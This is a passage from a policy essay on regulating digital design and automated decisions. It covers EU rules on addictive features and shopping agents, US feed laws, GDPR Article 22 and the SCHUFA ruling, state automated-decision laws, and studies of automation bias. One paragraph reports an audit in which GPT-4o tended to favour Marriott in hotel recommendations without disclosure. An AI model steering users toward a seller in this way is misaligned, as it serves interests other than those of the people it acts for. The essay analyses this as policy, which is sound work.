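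A separate rule would stop a business from using profiling to set personalised prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if it knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The proposal's definition of vulnerability includes age, disability, and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement.

Suppose an airline's software infers from a woman's searches that she is probably flying to a funeral, and raises the fare. Grief might well make her vulnerable under this definition. But if the software is only 70 per cent sure, the airline may not know with reasonable certainty that she is vulnerable, so it could profit from the guess without breaking the rule.

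CCIA Europe has the opposite worry, that companies would have to monitor their customers closely to find out who is vulnerable. This seems mistaken for advertising and pricing, because both articles state that businesses need not process extra personal data to identify vulnerable customers. The worry is more plausible elsewhere in the proposal, where businesses must consider vulnerabilities they could reasonably foresee.

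In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising doesn't contain one. A regulator would therefore probably have to rely on the general rules on unfair practices to act against the betting app that sends a man offers when he seems lonely, because he is an adult and loneliness inferred from his scrolling may not count as sensitive data. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that the proposal treats personalised advertising and addictive features too gently.

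### The off switch and the dispute over defaults

Article 17 of the proposal would require businesses to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Its examples are autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, certain interactions with AI, and engagement streaks, which reward people for coming back every day. The duty would apply if a company designed a feature to have this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it.

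*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says that "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate 2026 proposal to protect children online. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls the category made up. It points out that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and asks whether a law against "excessive" use would also make books and television addictive.

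ITIF is right that the law needs to distinguish absorbing products from compulsive ones, and that a gripping novel also keeps people up. But the case for an off switch doesn't depend on a medical diagnosis. In the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people with access to limits chose to restrict their own use, which is a good reason to offer them a switch. The comparison with novels is also limited, because a novel ends and its publisher doesn't adjust the next chapter to each reader's weak points.

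People who accept the category disagree about whether the features should be on or off by default. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, reports that the Commission rejected this option partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. EDRi, by contrast, had argued in *A fair digital future at risk* that companies should need explicit consent for features that demand a lot of attention or data.

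Domínguez de Olazábal argues that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves from something companies deliberately design and test. She compares the switch to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to get through. People's annoyance with the banners then became an argument for weakening privacy law. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) likewise warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will argue that a manipulative feature is lawful as long as people can turn it off.

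She cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weak evidence of what Europeans in general want, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action and because people who answer such consultations care unusually strongly about the subject.

Most users would probably keep the default. If one person in ten ever changes the setting, autoplay stays on for at least 90 per cent of people under the Commission's plan and off for at least 90 per cent under EDRi's. Neither figure would show what people want, just as Mary's contentment with her health plan couldn't show which plan suited her. The Commission's concern about users' experience has some merit, since many people in the screen-time experiment didn't want to change their use. Its concern about business models is harder to defend as consumer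 protection, because if a business would suffer badly when people had to ask for autoplay, many of them probably wouldn't ask.

Companies could instead set no default and make everyone choose when they first open an app. This would be a nuisance, and a company could still word the question to its own advantage. But it would at least record a decision, made before the user had spent a long time watching videos.

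The economic benefits of the Commission's proposals also depend on what people want. The Commission estimates that the proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year. *Digitale Fairness* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that they would cost businesses €678 million. The estimated benefits are about twenty times the costs, but they include the value of lost time, so they depend on how much of their time online people would rather have spent elsewhere and how many would use the switch.

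### Rules for agents that buy things

For AI agents, the proposal does make people choose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, describes the rules for software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would have to pick one of three settings:

- The agent asks before every contract.
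- It asks only in cases the consumer defines, such as purchases above a certain price.
- It never asks.

Consumers could change the setting at any time. They would keep their normal rights whichever option they picked, and an agent that asks for their agreement would have to show them the main terms first. These rules would not cover financial services.

If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has let it act without asking. Suppose a traveller lets her agent book any hotel in Lisbon under €150. If one chain pays the provider a commission, the agent would have to ask before booking there, but it could still book a room elsewhere on its own. Lawyers at William Fry compare this rule to the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their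 clients. They expect the rule to favour agents that people pay for by subscription over those funded by commissions.

This rule about money is sensible, but it wouldn't cover every reason an agent might favour a seller. In the audit by Rienecker and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to recommend Marriott without anyone having to pay for it. An agent with the same tendency could book a Marriott every time without a conflict of interest, and a traveller who had chosen never to confirm bookings wouldn't be told about it.

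American law has also begun to treat an agent's actions as its user's. In August 2026, a federal appeals court overturned a preliminary order that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the person who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems, at least under the federal law on computer misuse. The court ruled only on access to the shop and did not address whether the agent serves its user well once it has that access.

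### American feed laws and free speech

California and New York have gone further than the Commission on defaults, but only for minors. Their laws define an addictive feed broadly as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. A company may not show such a feed to a minor unless a parent agrees. It can still show search results and, in chronological order, posts from accounts the minor follows.

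This approach covers nearly all personalised ranking, so no one has to decide which features are compulsive. But it also covers harmless ranking, such as a feed that learns that a girl likes astronomy. A newest-first feed isn't always better, since the adults whom Guess and colleagues switched to one saw more untrustworthy content.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged California's law under the First Amendment, arguing that ranking posts is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of front-page stories. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards. But the Court left open whether this is also true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior.

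In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. It reasoned that the answer may depend on how each company's algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't win the argument for all its members at once. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

It remains an open question whether a feed counts as speech if the company applies no standards of its own in ranking it. A penalty for clickbait or low-quality news looks editorial because it reflects the company's standards, while a weight on predicted viewing time only follows what users do. A feed ranked only by what users do therefore has the weakest claim to be speech, and it is also the kind most likely to serve people's impulses. A company could strengthen its legal position by adding editorial rules, whether or not they made the feed less compulsive.

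Lawsuits let courts decide whether a design has already hurt someone. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for children, and imposed $375 million in penalties. The companies said they would appeal.

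Federal law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post, so the young woman's lawyers had to blame features such as endless scrolling instead of particular videos. The distinction makes sense up to a point, since a company can remove autoplay without removing any posts. But endless scrolling holds users' attention only if the posts interest them, so the companies can argue that a claim about design is really a claim about speech. Jurors also had to decide to what extent the apps had caused her troubles, which Meta attributed to other difficulties in her life. Because their verdict concerns her case alone, it doesn't show how many other users the same features have harmed.

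## The dispute over adopting automated decisions

The juries that ruled against Meta and YouTube judged harm that had already happened. When software refuses loans or stops benefits, governments can also act earlier, by requiring proof that it works before anyone uses it or by forbidding it for some decisions. Alternatively, they can let organisations adopt it widely and correct the errors that come to light. Many laws mix these approaches. The EU's AI Act, for instance, forbids using a person's profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime, sets conditions in advance for hiring and credit tools, and leaves most other software alone.

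### The cost of waiting and the burden of proof

People who want fast adoption argue that waiting also does harm. New's *Event Recap* describes a 2015 panel held by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Speakers from IBM and Palantir said that people fear algorithms because they don't understand them, and that this fear slows adoption and leads to bad regulation. The speakers wanted companies to monitor results, allow for bias in old data and avoid using a tool for a job it wasn't built for. But they were wary of turning these principles into law, because the right standard varies. Being 80 per cent certain that an algorithm works as intended might be enough for marketing but irresponsible for a self-driving car.

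Governments now make a similar case. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt AI faster and remove barriers to its use. The European Commission has proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws, and said it would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The Irish minister Helen McEntee says the member states' version would "simplify and streamline" the rules and keep high privacy standards (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

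The argument for adoption is strongest where people already decide badly. If the New York bail simulation was right, judges working without the model jailed many defendants each year who would have come back to court. But the simulation doesn't show whether the tool another city is about to buy is any good.

The other side wants the organisation using the software to carry the burden of proof, as Wang and colleagues propose for predictive systems. EPIC, an American privacy group, told Colorado officials in October 2026 that many of their draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The Dutch and Australian benefit scandals support this side, since both governments took years to stop schemes that were hurting people.

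Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone discovers the errors. Suppose a benefits office's software wrongly refuses 300 people, one in five of them appeals, and every appeal succeeds. The office corrects 60 errors and never learns of the other 240, so its records show only a fifth of the wrongful refusals.

A policy of correcting errors as they appear therefore needs strong rights to information. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used their right to see their data to defend themselves at work, and that a trade union institute found the omnibus would weaken such rights. Anyone who wants to adopt automated decisions now and correct their errors later has a reason to oppose that part of the omnibus.

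Requiring proof first is also difficult, because nobody can measure how a tool performs on real cases without trying it on some. A small pilot, like Amsterdam's, is one way to get that evidence. It would also be odd to require proof only for software, when a caseworker who wrongly refuses one claim in ten never has to pass such a test.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions, which the EU's highest court set out in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

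1. There is a decision about the person.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

"Solely" means that no human has a real influence on the result. A decision is still solely automated if a clerk approves every output without looking at the file. A refusal of child benefit has a legal effect because it settles what the law entitles someone to. The regulation's introductory notes give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of covered decisions. A film recommendation would hardly ever have a significant enough effect, so Article 22 mostly doesn't apply to feeds.

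There are three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Any law that authorises automation must include safeguards.

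For years it was unclear whether Article 22 banned automated decisions or only let people opt out of them. IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* objected in 2017 that the text seemed to create an opt-out, while draft guidance from European regulators treated it as a ban. The difference matters because people can opt out only of decisions they know about. The court settled the question in 2023 by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no one invokes it.

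The case concerned a German woman, known as OQ, whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused, citing trade secrecy, to reveal which facts it had used or how much each counted. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

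If that were right, nobody would owe OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. To close this gap, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

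A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this was the least obvious step, since a score isn't plainly a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's account of what banks do. The ruling therefore leaves unclear how it applies to lenders that follow scores less closely. A bank that refuses 98 in every 100 applicants with a low score surely draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70 in every 100 after its staff read each file may not. The same score could then be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank and only information when it goes to the second, although SCHUFA may not know how either bank uses it.

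The ruling brought many more companies within Article 22, including firms that rate people for others and never deal with them directly. In February 2025, the court added to companies' duties in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It held that people can demand a clear explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

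### The rules in late 2026

| Place | Rule in December 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 22, as widened by the SCHUFA ruling | Tighter since 2023, though the Commission has proposed loosening it |
| UK | Most automated decisions allowed, with safeguards | Looser |
| US federal agencies | Minimum practices for "high-impact" AI | Looser than the previous guidance |
| Colorado | Notice, correction and human review from 1 January 2027 | Looser than the 2024 law it replaces, but stricter than having no law in force |
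| California | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal from 1 January 2027 | Tighter |

The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. At present, a lender that could easily have staff read its applications may struggle to show that automation is "necessary".

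Member states pushed back against the proposed changes to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. EDRi, a campaign group, welcomed this, and in *The Digital Omnibus* it calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the omnibus has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next. Article 22 remains unchanged until they agree on a text.

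A separate part of the package would delay the AI Act's conditions for high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the proposed dates as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities aren't ready. The delay wouldn't change what the rules eventually require.

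Britain inherited Article 22 and has now replaced most of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a company can automate most significant decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions. It must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, remain largely forbidden. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that means. The main change is that an applicant now has to challenge an automated refusal that the lender would previously have had to justify automating.

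The American memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers only federal agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. Although the government emphasises speed, agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum replaced Biden administration guidance under which agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human decision where practicable.

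Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* explains that the old law required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one is mainly about notice and disclosure.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Advertising, product recommendations, search and content moderation are exempt. An organisation must announce that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain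 language what part the tool played. That person can then correct false data, but not the score, and can ask for a human to reconsider the case "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, offenders first get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

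The dispute has since moved to the detailed rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published, and an official estimate of what they will cost. It would rather disclose categories of data sources than name each one, and it doesn't want to disclose final scores because it says this could help fraudsters and competitors. A rejected tenant would then be in much the same position as OQ, but without the score.

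The Chamber's best point is against the draft's presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output about someone and the decision matched it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer looked at substantial information independently. The company is also the only party likely to have such evidence. Without the presumption, a rejected tenant would have to prove how a reviewer they don't know reached the decision.

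California's rules add detail to an existing state privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules exempt small businesses but give people more protections, including an explanation before the company uses the tool and, in most cases, either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. However, they apply only when software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

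If a California landlord's software scores prospective tenants and a trained employee reviews each score before deciding, the state's rules don't apply, no matter how often the employee agrees with the software. Colorado's rules would still apply if the score affected the outcome. Article 22 and the British Act resemble California's rules in that they don't cover decisions in which a human has real influence, although after SCHUFA the score itself may still count as an automated decision. All these laws also rely on a human to reconsider contested decisions, so it matters a great deal whether human review works.

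### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, they made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

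Training people to be sceptical of automated advice may not be enough to stop them adopting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. All then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who got sound advice scored 85 per cent on average, and those who got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent. The trial was small, and doctors might take more care with a real patient in front of them.

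People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right. Most of the judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The risk is greater when the machine seldom errs. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer spots 60 per cent of the wrong refusals but also overturns 10 per cent of the right ones. Reviewing every refusal would correct 30 mistakes but introduce 95 new ones. If 30 of the 50 people wrongly refused appeal, along with 70 of the others, reviewing only the appeals would correct 18 mistakes and introduce 7.

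| | Review every refusal | Review appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 30 | 18 |
| Right refusals overturned | 95 | 7 |

When the reviewer checks every decision, about three-quarters of their interventions are mistakes. A manager who noticed this would probably tell the reviewer to trust the software, and the reviewer would soon approve nearly all of its decisions. When the reviewer checks only appeals, most interventions are correct, but 32 of the 50 wrongly refused people get no remedy, compared with 20 when every decision is checked.

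Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Worse, he thinks the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would otherwise struggle to defend a dubious risk score can say that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the caseworker, not on the officials who bought the tool or the company that sold it.

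Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that experiments support the kind of oversight they plan. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. His argument about legitimacy applies strongly to California's rules, under which adding a qualified reviewer removes the duty to explain the tool. It applies less strongly to M-25-21, whose requirements apply whether or not a human is involved.

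### When review works

Other evidence suggests that human review can work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault in the Allegheny child-protection tool showed staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the family's records and the caller's account of what had happened.

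A Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women had even better results, which Hernström and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This group's radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under normal reading. They did 44 per cent fewer readings, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

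The Swedish results are compatible with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately made 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong. Accurate software can improve the average result and still mislead doctors in the cases it gets wrong. A screening programme may reasonably accept that trade-off. But a good average is little help to somebody whose benefit claim the software has wrongly refused, because they need the human reviewer to catch that mistake.

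In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Human review is therefore most promising when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, such as what the applicant said on the phone.

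Colorado's definition of meaningful review includes several sensible conditions. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, know the tool's limitations and "not default to the system output". Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained person who can override the decision, which leaves out the last three conditions.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a reviewer has defaulted to the output, but an organisation can make reviewers less likely to do so. It can have them record their own view before they see the score. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs like this, which make people think before accepting advice, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them least. An organisation can also plant cases with known errors and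 measure how many its reviewers catch, as airports do by projecting images of fake weapons onto baggage scans.

Human review takes time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Suppose a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide a case properly and 2 minutes to approve the software's answer. Deciding 1,000 refusals properly would take about 333 hours, while approving them would take about 33. If 100 people appealed, the caseworker could give the full 20 minutes only to those cases and to 50 other refusals picked at random, which would take 50 hours. After a few months, the random cases would show how many people are wrongly refused but never appeal. Colorado law guarantees human review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, so an organisation could argue that 50 hours is reasonable and 333 is not, or that even 50 is too many.
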